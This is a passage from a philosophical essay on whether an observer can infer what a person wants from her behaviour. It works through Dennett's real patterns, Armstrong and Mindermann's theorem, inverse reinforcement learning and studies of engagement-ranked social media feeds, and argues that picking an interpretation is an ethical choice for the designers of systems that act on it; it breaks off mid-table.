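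McAllister argues that if any pattern in a set of data is real, then all of them are. He begins with arithmetic. For any data E and any pattern A of the same length, there is a remainder R such that

E = A + R

R is whatever the pattern gets wrong. Scientists often split the same data in several ways. For example, oceanographers find that the sea stands about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to the uneven distribution of mass inside the Earth. The sea is also about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and they attribute differences on this scale to causes such as tides, currents and wind. An oceanographer studying the Earth's rotation can treat the 0.2 metres as noise, but an engineer working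 on the canal has to account for it.

So far, this only supports the claim that purposes select patterns. McAllister then asks how to tell which patterns reflect something in the world. He rules out any test that depends on the observer's preferences. A scientist may prefer to work on patterns with less than 10 per cent noise, but that preference isn't evidence of what exists.

McAllister applies this to both tests he finds in Dennett's paper. He says that if a pattern predicts new data badly, this shows only that it comes with more noise than people first thought, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He also argues that compression is an unreliable test, because how far a pattern compresses the data depends on what else affected them. Suppose Ruth really wants to learn Italian, but bus strikes and a sick child keep her at home for most of a year. Her wish may still be why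 she attends the few classes she does, yet "Ruth wants to stay at home" could be the shorter description of that year.

Dennett could accept this example without giving up his test. He had already said that frame F contains no bar code pattern, although the same program produced it. McAllister wants patterns to be evidence of causes, whereas Dennett wants them to be descriptions that someone could use. A cause that noise has completely hidden is still a cause, but nobody can use it to predict anything. McAllister's point implies that, in value learning, the shortest description of what a person did may not identify the want that motivated her.

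McAllister's argument that every pattern has a cause is less convincing. He reasons that the world produced all the data, so something in the world must have produced each part that adds up to it. But suppose someone tosses a coin eighty times and offers the results as a pattern in Ruth's attendance. The remainder R will correct the sequence wherever it is wrong, so the two will add up to her actual attendance, even though the sequence came from the coin and nothing in Ruth's life caused it. Similarly, 5 can be written as 1,000 minus 995 without there ever having been 1,000 of anything.

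Compression does distinguish the coin's pattern from better ones. A plain list of whether Ruth attended each of the eighty classes takes 80 bits. Stating that she went to 18 of them, and then which 18, takes only about 65. Stating the coin sequence takes 80 bits, and correcting it to match her attendance takes about 80 more. Even if McAllister is right that both patterns are real, designers would have a good reason to ignore the coin.

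In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter version of Dennett's test, in which a pattern is real only if it supports predictions that no more economical pattern could supply. McAllister also criticises this version, objecting that it allows at most one real pattern in any set of data and that they give no reason to think the world produces only one. If Ladyman and Ross were right, Brown and Jones couldn't both have found a real pattern in Ella, and designers would have something definite to look for.

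### Millhouse's stricter test

Tyler Millhouse proposed another test in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). He thought Dennett had overlooked the work an interpreter does before there is anything to compress. To illustrate the problem, the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a fellow, describes an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that seemed to show the fish considering other people's points of view. The researchers wanted to warn neuroscientists that they may add a pattern when they process and interpret their measurements, which they have to do before they can see any activity in them.

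On Millhouse's account, the more complicated the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is. He measures the interpretation's complexity by the length of a computer program that takes a description of the physical system and returns the states the pattern attributes to it. If a short program can do this faithfully, the system really has the pattern. A chess computer meets this test because a few rules convert the contents of its memory into positions on a board. Interpreting a kitchen clock as playing the same game would require a table stating which position each minute stood for. That table would be as long as the game and would contain all of the chess.

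Like Dennett's test, this one excludes far-fetched interpretations such as the story about Ella and the chocolates. It may also distinguish between interpretations that predict behaviour equally well, because it depends on how the pattern relates to the system's workings, not just on what the system does. Two computers can give the same answers by different methods, and an engineer who opened them could see which method each used. If Ruth's brain contained a state that a short program could translate as a wish to learn Italian, and nothing that such a program could translate as a wish to stay at home, Joan would have a strong case.

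But both translations might be short. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a task differ by at most c bits, where c is the same for every task. Millhouse considers this good enough for practical purposes, and for a kitchen clock it is, because the table grows with every move while c stays the same. In a close contest, though, Joan's program could be 20 bits shorter than Colin's in one language and longer in another, and the choice between the languages might again depend on what people found convenient.

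### How much an error should count

Gładziejewski is mainly interested in how brains learn patterns, but one of his examples shows where purposes matter. He compares three models of the sixteen digits 0110111001101110. The first, "repeat 01 eight times", is very short but gets ten digits wrong. The second, "repeat 01101111 twice", is longer and gets two wrong. The third is the full list of digits. To keep the sums simple, he counts only the digits in each model and adds one bit for each error. The table includes a fourth model that he doesn't mention, and shows how the totals change if each error adds more or less than one bit.

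| Model | Length | Errors | Total at ½ bit per error | Total at 1 bit | Total at 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 52 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| List all sixteen digits | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A person who doesn't mind errors much should use "repeat 01", which has the lowest total when each error adds less than 0.6 of a bit. Above that, the fourth model is best. The penalty for each error represents the person's purposes, and it changes which model she should use, but "repeat 01" makes ten errors whatever the penalty is. No penalty makes "repeat 01101111" the best choice, because the fourth model is just as short and makes no errors. At one bit per error, "repeat 01101111" was the best of the three models in the original example, so it would still seem best to someone who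 hadn't thought of the fourth.

Gładziejewski adds a consideration that seems to leave less room for purposes. If the person uses an ideal code, in which more probable things get shorter descriptions, the model with the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data:

total length = −log P(M) − log P(D|M)

Here P(M) is how probable the model M was before anyone saw the data D, and P(D|M) is how probable the data are if the model is correct. Someone who only wants to know which model is most probable can't choose how much errors should count, because the formula determines that. But she still has to decide which models to consider and start with a probability for each. Gładziejewski describes a similar situation in theories on which the brain works by reducing its prediction errors. The mathematics automatically balances simplicity against accuracy, but evolution,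 development and learning have already shaped the kinds of model the brain can use, and practical needs have influenced all three.

Designers are in much the same position. A company might look for the most probable account of what Ruth wants, regardless of convenience. But if its engineers consider only models in which people make random mistakes, they exclude Joan's interpretation, and no amount of data will lead them to it.

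### Agents and frames of reference

Researchers have recently asked whether even agency depends on an observer's choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame. The term comes from physics, where a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the platform. They consider four properties that philosophers have proposed as essential to an agent: it is an individual, distinct from its surroundings; it is the source of its own actions; it has goals; and it adapts. They argue that each depends on a frame.

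A thermostat can illustrate all four. An engineer may draw its boundary around the dial on the wall or include the boiler. Depending on which causes she includes, either the thermostat or the cold air turns on the heating. She can say that the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but unless she restricts what can be a goal, she can also say that a rock has the goal of staying where it is. When the boiler comes on, she may say that the thermostat is adapting to the cold or that it is following a fixed rule.

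McGregor and colleagues prove a related result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), with formal details in a 2025 companion paper. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, which may be partly random, and ask when an observer can interpret it as acting optimally given some beliefs and goals. They show that she always can, although the interpretation may be trivial. For instance, she could credit the system with a goal that every possible action serves equally well.

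They also ask when an interpretation of this kind is specific enough to allow only one way of behaving. This is possible only for systems that don't act at random. If tossing a coin between two actions is the best thing to do, both actions must be equally good, so always choosing the first would be just as good. Several interpretations may still fit a system that never acts at random, so observers can't use this result to find its one true goal.

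Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a stronger conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine methods that infer goals from behaviour and methods that look for goals in the internal states of AI models, find problems in the assumptions of both, and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their title suggests that observers create the goals they see, but that doesn't follow. Measuring a passenger's speed requires choosing a frame of reference, and an observer who has chosen one can still get the speed wrong.

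The comparison with speed has the same weakness as Davidson's comparison with temperature. A physicist can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to another by adding or subtracting the train's speed, but nobody has a formula for converting Joan's account of Ruth into Colin's.

### How much is left to discover

None of the arguments above supports the claim that purposes create patterns, not even McAllister's, which allows the most patterns. If purposes did create them, designers could never be wrong about what Ruth wants, because she would want whatever they needed her to want.

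If purposes only select patterns, designers choose a question about Ruth and discover the answer. A college planning its rooms can ask how often she will come to class, while a charity for adult learners can ask what would help her to come more often. Both answers may be true. Designers go wrong when they change the question without noticing. A model that predicts attendance well enough to plan rooms doesn't show that Ruth prefers to stay at home, and a company that used it to decide which courses to offer her would need new evidence of what she prefers. There may also be cases like Ella's, in which designers could discover nothing more from the intentional stance and would have to choose.

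If purposes also set the standard for correctness, designers decide both what question to ask and what counts as a correct answer. A bookseller deciding whether to order a textbook for Ruth needs to predict only what she will do each September. By that standard, it may be correct to say that she wants to learn Italian. A tutor who would have to keep every Saturday morning free needs to know whether she will keep coming, and by that standard it may be incorrect. No answer holds for every purpose, and Ruth could reasonably complain if a tutoring service relied on the bookseller's answer to charge her for a year of lessons. But once the tutor has said what he needs to know, whether his answer is correct depends on whether Ruth keeps coming on Saturdays, not on what he would like.

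## Two ways in which interpretations of the same person can compete

Brown and Jones disagreed about what Ella would do, so one of them had to be wrong. Two people can also predict exactly the same behaviour but attribute different wants to the person, and then neither will ever win a bet against the other. Joan and Colin come close to this, since both expect Ruth to enrol next September and stop by November.

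An invented example shows how the two kinds of competition differ. Over 100 evenings of watching videos on her phone, Nora put the phone away by 11 p.m. on 70 and watched until 1 a.m. on the other 30. Her work calendar shows 31 hard days, meaning days when she worked past 7 p.m.

| | Stopped by eleven | Watched until one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary day | 67 | 2 | 69 |
| After a hard day | 3 | 28 | 31 |
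| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Here are three interpretations of her:

- **A:** Nora wants to stop at eleven, and the 30 late evenings are noise.
- **B:** Nora wants to watch late after hard days and to stop at eleven otherwise. Only 5 evenings are noise.
- **C:** Nora always wants to stop at eleven, but hard days break her self-control. The same 5 evenings are noise.

### Noise tolerance decides between A and B

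The formula for the number of bits needed to describe the noise in Dennett's frames also works for Nora's evenings. A has 30 exceptions in 100 evenings, which take 100 × H(0.30), or about 88 bits, to specify. B has 5 exceptions, which take 100 × H(0.05), or about 29 bits. B's rule is longer because it has to mention hard days, but B still gives the shorter description unless the extra words take more than 59 bits.

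This assumes that the interpreter already has Nora's calendar. Without it, recording which 31 days were hard would take about 89 more bits, and A would be shorter than B. The interpreter can't save those bits by calling a day hard whenever Nora stays up late, because B would then be true by definition and would predict nothing.

Most people who want to predict Nora aren't looking for the shortest record. Suppose that a phone company wants to restart her phone at midnight to install updates, preferably without interrupting her. If it follows A, it restarts the phone every night and interrupts her on 30 evenings. If it follows B, it checks her calendar and waits until morning after a hard day, so it interrupts her on 2 evenings and delays an update needlessly on 3. If every mistake costs e and every check of the calendar costs c, the totals are

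A: 30e

B: 5e + 100c

B is better only if c is less than a quarter of e. A company that thinks an interrupted video hardly matters has good reason to tolerate A's errors, but a doctor treating Nora for insomnia should ask about her work. Dennett described this trade-off between a simple pattern with many errors and a complicated one with few.

### No prediction decides between B and C

B and C both predict that Nora will watch until one after the next hard day. They are wrong about the same five evenings, and the phone company would do the same thing under either. Neither changing how much a mistake matters nor observing ten thousand more evenings of the same kind would help choose between them. Their rules are also about equally long, because each mentions hard days once, B in describing what Nora wants and C in describing her self-control. Yet anyone deciding whether to lock Nora's phone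 after a hard day would need to know which was right.

New circumstances might seem to let us choose between competing interpretations. Economists infer people's preferences partly to predict how those people will act in situations that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much, so past behaviour alone gave little idea of what a tax cut would do. Researchers inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of other tax rates.

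Nora's friends could likewise look beyond her evenings. If one of them asks her at breakfast about the night before, she may say that she enjoyed the video, which fits B, or that she wishes she had gone to bed, which fits C. But someone who favours B can reply that Nora says what her friends expect to hear, and the two interpretations then agree about breakfast too. If defenders of B have to add a new excuse every week, its description grows and C becomes the better interpretation. Ordinary evidence can therefore defeat a particular version of B or C. This leaves open whether enough evidence, together with a preference for short descriptions, would always identify what Nora wants.

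### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it would not, even for an observer who already knows the person's whole policy π and can predict her perfectly. They count a planner p and a reward function R as a candidate pair only if together they reproduce that policy exactly, so that p(R) = π. This excludes interpretations like A, which gets some of the behaviour wrong, but keeps rivals like B and C (ignoring Nora's five exceptions).

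Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π. The proof takes one line, which is to let the planner return π whatever the reward function is. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting above all to win the Tour de France, if what she wants has no effect on the process that produces her behaviour.

The table lists five of the pairs that fit Nora's evenings.

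| | Wants after an ordinary day | Wants after a hard day | How her wants lead to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | To stop | To watch | She does what she wants |
| C | To stop | To stop | She does what she wants, except after hard days |
| B reversed | To watch | To stop | She does the opposite of what she wants |
| C reversed | To watch | To watch | She does the opposite of what she wants, except after hard days |
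| No wants | Nothing | Nothing | She behaves this way whatever she wants |

The reversed pairs come from a construction that works for everyone. For any planner p, define a planner −p that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who competently pursues what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.

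B reversed sounds absurd, but C reversed is believable. On this account, Nora would like to watch until one every night, but she normally goes to bed out of a sense of duty, and after a hard day she finally does as she likes. On all 100 evenings, C and C reversed differ about what she wants.

A system that tried to help Nora without ruling out any of these rewards would take a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted reward signals. It implies that, whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

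### Simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists who have too many hypotheses usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that preferring the simplest pairs by this measure favours some of the least helpful ones.

Any pair that reproduces Nora's behaviour already contains a description of it, since a program can run the planner on the reward function and obtain the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into the pair on which she has no wants. For every pair (p, R) that reproduces her behaviour, therefore,

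K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where p_π is the planner that returns π whatever she wants, 0 is a reward function that gives everything the same number, and c is a small constant. No pair can be much simpler than the one on which Nora wants nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the pair on which Nora always wants to do exactly what she does. In an example with only two kinds of evening, that pair is B, which seems sensible enough, but extended to her whole life, it would imply that she wanted to miss every train she has missed.

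Simplicity can't rule out the reversed pairs either. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are nearly the same length.

All these results depend on the programming language, as Millhouse's test does. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account of Nora was the simplest because it could be written as a single character. But they could do this deliberately only if they already knew which account was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the unhelpful pairs are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

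They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a real person is much longer than the simplest pairs. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's wants and faults would have to include the size of each such effect, and thousands of years of work on rationality haven't produced a simple formula for them. Even if this argument is wrong, the reversed pairs are still as simple as the originals.

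Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. They show that similar problems arise if the measure includes a program's running time. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude the simplest unhelpful pairs, but someone could satisfy it by combining two of those pairs, using one for half of Nora's situations and the other for the rest.

### What normative assumptions supply

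People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One such assumption is that people seldom do the opposite of what they want, which would exclude B reversed. Another is that what Nora says at breakfast counts for more than what she does at midnight, which would favour C if she regrets her late nights. Nobody could check either assumption against the record of her evenings without already knowing what she wanted on those evenings.

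People only partly agree about such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. These findings make it harder to settle the matter by asking Nora how she would like to be interpreted.

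They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison may be too strong, because if there is a fact about what Nora wants, it is a fact about her psychology, and the missing assumption might be an ordinary scientific one, such as that long working days weaken self-control. But to test this assumption, a researcher would have to identify occasions when people's self-control had failed, which would require some idea of what they had wanted.

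### Learning more by assuming more

The simplest remedy is to assume a planner. A designer who assumes that Nora is rational apart from random slips has ruled out C before looking at any data. Even this doesn't give a unique reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a standard result on what remains undetermined. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation s a number. The reward functions r and

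r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

lead to the same behaviour, where a is the action, s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen and γ measures how much the person cares about the next step compared with this one. Whatever Φ adds in one situation it takes away in the one before, so over time the additions cancel, apart from a starting amount that the person can't affect. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different environments. They can't resolve the choice of planner in the same way.

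Researchers can also assume what a person wants and infer the person's faults. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes an algorithm that used 215 combinations of settings to recover biases in what simulated agents paid attention to. The researchers gave the algorithm the agents' reward function and suggested inferring rewards and biases together in future work.

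False beliefs are one kind of fault that researchers have learned to separate from wants. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who watches two short clips of a robot and picks the one she prefers. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip. But people also care about where a clip leaves things. A chess player may prefer a clip in which her side captures the queen, although all she wants is to win, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip as

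r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where r is the reward at each step and V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the clip's final situation. Her expectations may be mistaken.

They prove that this separates her goals from her beliefs if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function represents her preferences among complete futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the future she imagines following it, and that she imagines every future using the same picture of how the world works. In that picture, the starting situation doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run. Given these axioms, if some r and V together explain all her choices between clips, then r ranks complete futures as she does, even if V rests on false beliefs. This is possible because V depends only on how a clip ends, so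 when two clips end in the same situation, V cancels out and only the rewards can explain her choice.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. Its typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

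The method requires the person to see enough of the outcome to judge whether it meets her goals, so a record of her actions is not enough. It also assumes that she picks the clip she prefers more often than not. Seeing the outcome could help if Nora stays up late because she wrongly thinks a video will help her sleep. But if, after a hard day, she compares two clips of her evenings and picks the late one, someone who favours C could call the choice another lapse, while the method would treat it as evidence of what she wants.

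Another approach is to assume that the person errs less as she learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees what a learner does but not how much she enjoys it. A film service is in this position when a new customer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They consider two assumptions about the learner.

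The weaker assumption is that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average gap between her results and those of the best single choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. But the observer can't learn the rest of her preferences. A customer who always picks thrillers may dislike everything else, or she may like every genre equally, and no algorithm can determine which from her choices.

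The stronger assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that approach their true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often she makes each choice. If she learns at a typical rate, tries every option and lets none become too rare, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The observer also has to know how rational she is (the β in the formula) and set the zero point of the rewards by convention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that guarantees also hold for two less demanding measures of error, one of which depends only on how well the observer's best guess at her favourite option would serve her. They acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

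Their method would never produce C. An observer who ignores Nora's calendar would infer from her 70 early and 30 late evenings that she prefers stopping to watching by ln(70/30)/β, about 0.85/β, which agrees with A. An observer who treats hard days separately would infer from the 28 late and 3 early evenings after them that she then prefers watching by ln(28/3)/β, about 2.2/β, which agrees with B. A lapse that keeps recurring after hard days never fades, so the method counts it as something Nora wants.

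Some biases are permanent in this way. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer who sees only a person's choices can't always tell whether she is biased. Suppose 40 per cent of the videos on one channel are good, and Nora remembers 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones as good. She will then remember 0.9 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 48 per cent of the channel's videos as good. If she misremembers every channel's videos at these rates, she will choose channels exactly as an unbiased person would if the channels really were as good as Nora remembers. However long an observer watches, they can do no better than chance at guessing which of the two people is choosing.

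An experiment can sometimes tell such interpretations apart. A person with confirmation bias who is already confident reinterprets disappointments as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the person is confident enough initially, a long enough run of deliberate disappointments will expose the bias, because an unbiased person gives up on the channel and a biased one stays. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the person already believes. It also assumes that both the biased and the unbiased person want good videos, so it can reveal a fault in how Nora learns but not which kind of evening she wants.

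### Which rivalry Dennett's argument covers

Dennett's argument covers competing interpretations like A and B, which predict different behaviour, as Jones and Brown did in their bets and in their forecasts about Ella. Dennett left the choice to the observer because people differ in how much an error matters to them and how much effort they can put into avoiding it. These reasons don't apply to B and C, because they lead to the same errors and take the same effort to use.

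Dennett did mention a case like B and C in his footnote about the device, whose observers agree on everything it will do but disagree about which of its steps are mistakes. He said the question of which observers were right had no answer. His argument about bets doesn't support that conclusion, because people who predict the same behaviour have nothing to bet on. The claim that designers must choose between B and C therefore has to rest on Armstrong and Mindermann's result rather than Dennett's argument.

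Their result is about behaviour alone, so it leaves open whether something inside Nora favours B or C. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this possibility with Alice, a poker player with a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet rather than folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

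If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would reveal what she wanted, as long as the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" represented those things. Nora's brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what its states represent before using them to decide between B and C.

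## Why picking an interpretation becomes an ethical choice when a system acts on it

Suppose Nora's phone company adds a feature that can lock her screen at eleven. If she wants to watch late after hard days (interpretation B), the lock stops her from doing what she wants. If she wants to stop at eleven but loses her self-control after hard days (interpretation C), the lock helps her do what she wants. Her record of 100 evenings fits B and C equally well, but the engineers still have to decide what the phone will do after her next hard day.

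An argument in six steps leads from cases like this to the conclusion that the engineers are making an ethical choice:

1. More than one interpretation of a person fits the evidence about her.
2. Where the evidence doesn't decide between them, the interpreter's purposes do.
3. A value learner has to act on some interpretation.
4. Different interpretations lead it to treat the person differently.
5. The purposes that decide how to treat a person concern what the designers owe her.
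6. Designers who pick an interpretation therefore make an ethical choice.

Dennett was writing about prediction and did not make this argument. Its first two steps apply his claims about patterns, together with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, to the people who design a system. The later steps depend on the system acting.

### Choosing before the evidence is in

Perhaps a year of conversations with Nora, or a good enough brain scan, would show that C is correct. Nobody has described a real person whose wants would remain undecided however much anyone learned about her. A critic could then say that engineers who had assumed B made a factual mistake about what Nora wanted, because there was never a choice to make.

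But the engineers have to release the phone before anyone has done this research. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive chooses which mistake to risk, even though the patient already has a particular infection. The engineers make the same kind of choice, even if there is a fact about what Nora wants. The argument therefore requires only that several interpretations fit the evidence designers have when the system acts.

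This makes the argument easier to defend, but it then shows only that the engineers are deciding how to treat Nora without knowing what she wants, not that they are deciding what she wants.

The interpreter's purposes may not explain why an engineer breaks the tie in favour of B, but he can't justify that choice from Nora's record. He might assume that people are rational apart from random slips only because the last project did. That assumption rules out C, so Nora's phone stays unlocked without anyone having thought about her. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made a similar point about scientists. He claimed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and that scientists who make it "unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control. He left it to psychologists and sociologists to determine whether working scientists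 consciously make such a judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis.

### Leaving the phone alone

If the engineers try to avoid the choice by never locking the phone, Nora gets exactly what she would have got from engineers who were certain of B. If C is correct, she keeps losing sleep after every hard day, although the company could have helped her.

Asking Nora is a better idea, and it may often be enough. If she wants the lock both at breakfast and at midnight, the engineers have a good reason to give it to her. But if she asks for the lock at breakfast and tries to remove it at midnight, the phone can follow only one of these instructions, and the engineers have to decide which. Programming the phone to treat both B and C as possible doesn't avoid this decision, because at one minute past eleven the screen will be either locked or unlocked.

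An app that only showed Nora a chart of her evenings would not have to choose an interpretation. The argument applies to systems that do something to or for a person, and it is weaker when a system gives her information and lets her decide what to do.

### Feeds ranked by what people do and by what they say

Different interpretations sometimes lead to the same actions. The phone company would restart Nora's phone on the same nights whether it believed B or C. If real products were usually like this, designers could pick whichever interpretation was easiest to program.

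Social media companies can rank posts by what users do or by what users say they want. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with two alternatives.

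The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and covered the page so the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

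The table gives the difference between the algorithm's feed and the most recent tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers about the most recent tweets varied.

| What users reported | Engagement feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
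| Anger the user felt | +0.27 |
| How favourably the user felt about opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement was some guide to what they said they wanted. But with political tweets, engagement led the algorithm to choose ones they wanted less.

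Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user by scoring every tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and keeping the ten highest. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship than the engagement feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Users also saw less hostility towards their own side and about the same amount towards the other side.

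Nobody used this third feed, which the researchers simulated afterwards from about twenty tweets per person. The engagement algorithm had selected around half of those tweets, so a feed drawn from all of Twitter might look different. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Still, the study shows that two common ways of inferring what the same people want can produce noticeably different feeds.

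It also includes a literal example of designers breaking a tie. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers first chose among them at random. When they instead broke ties by whether tweets expressed hostility towards political opponents, users saw much less of it, without seeing more from their own side. The users' scores gave no reason to prefer either method. The researchers tried the new one because it might divide people less.

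A later study compared feeds with people's general values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

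Epstein and colleagues think that replies may be part of the reason. People tended to like posts that matched their values, but the match was much weaker for posts they replied to, and for Democrats it was slightly negative. According to documentation Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If people often reply because they are annoyed, the algorithm will show them more of what annoys them. The researchers had few replies to study and have not tested this explanation experimentally. Whatever its effects, the weight of 27 is a normative assumption if anyone treats the ranking as a measure of what users want, because it sets how much a reply counts relative to a like.

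Asking users doesn't produce a single alternative either. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged a news feed as a whole, for instance by whether it balanced different perspectives. Someone could want each of ten posts and still dislike a feed of all ten. When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

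### A company with commercial reasons

A social media company might say that it ranks by engagement to sell advertising, and that it has no view about what its users really want. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that companies with this business model have an incentive to keep people on their sites longer. This is an objection to the claim that the purposes behind the choice concern what designers owe the person, since many of those purposes concern money.

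But a choice can be open to ethical criticism whatever the chooser had in mind. A landlord who buys cheap wiring to save money may never think about his tenants' safety, but they can still complain that he should have. Nora's phone company may leave her phone unlocked because people who watch more videos use more data. If C is correct, she can object that it profited from a weakness it could have helped her resist. The fifth step should therefore say that what designers owe the person is among the considerations that ought to decide the choice, not that it always decides it.

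Calling the engineers' choice ethical doesn't mean that any answer is as good as any other. There may be a right answer about what the company owes Nora, in which case the engineers would have something to discover. But they would be discovering how to treat Nora when they don't know what she wants, and they couldn't learn that by studying her evenings more closely.

### Why winning bets is not enough

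Jones's winnings showed that his pattern was real. Success at betting on what someone will do is a much worse guide to what to do for them, even when betting on one interpretation wins more often than betting on its rivals.

One reason is that Jones loses his own money when he is wrong, but if the phone company wrongly locks Nora's phone, she loses her evening. A bettor who wants to get rich has no reason to consider the danger to someone else.

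A bettor can also adjust his stake. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, compares betting that the ice on a lake will hold with trying to skate on it. Someone who is fairly confident can bet a small sum at suitable odds, but a skater can't choose to fall only partway through the ice. Jones can also offset his losses with winnings from other bets. Someone who followed Jones's interpretation and so failed to watch over Ella could not make up for her death by being right about many of her dinners.

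Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If the phone locks at eleven every night, a program that predicts Nora will stop watching at eleven will be right every time, even if she hates the lock. Once the system starts to act, its success at predicting her may show only how much control it has over her.

### When to lock the phone

Jeffrey shows how to decide whether to skate by putting a value on each possible outcome, multiplying it by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. The same method works for Nora's phone. Let h be the harm of locking it when B is correct, and b the benefit of locking it when C is correct. If leaving it unlocked counts as zero, the values are

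| | B is correct | C is correct |
|---|---|---|
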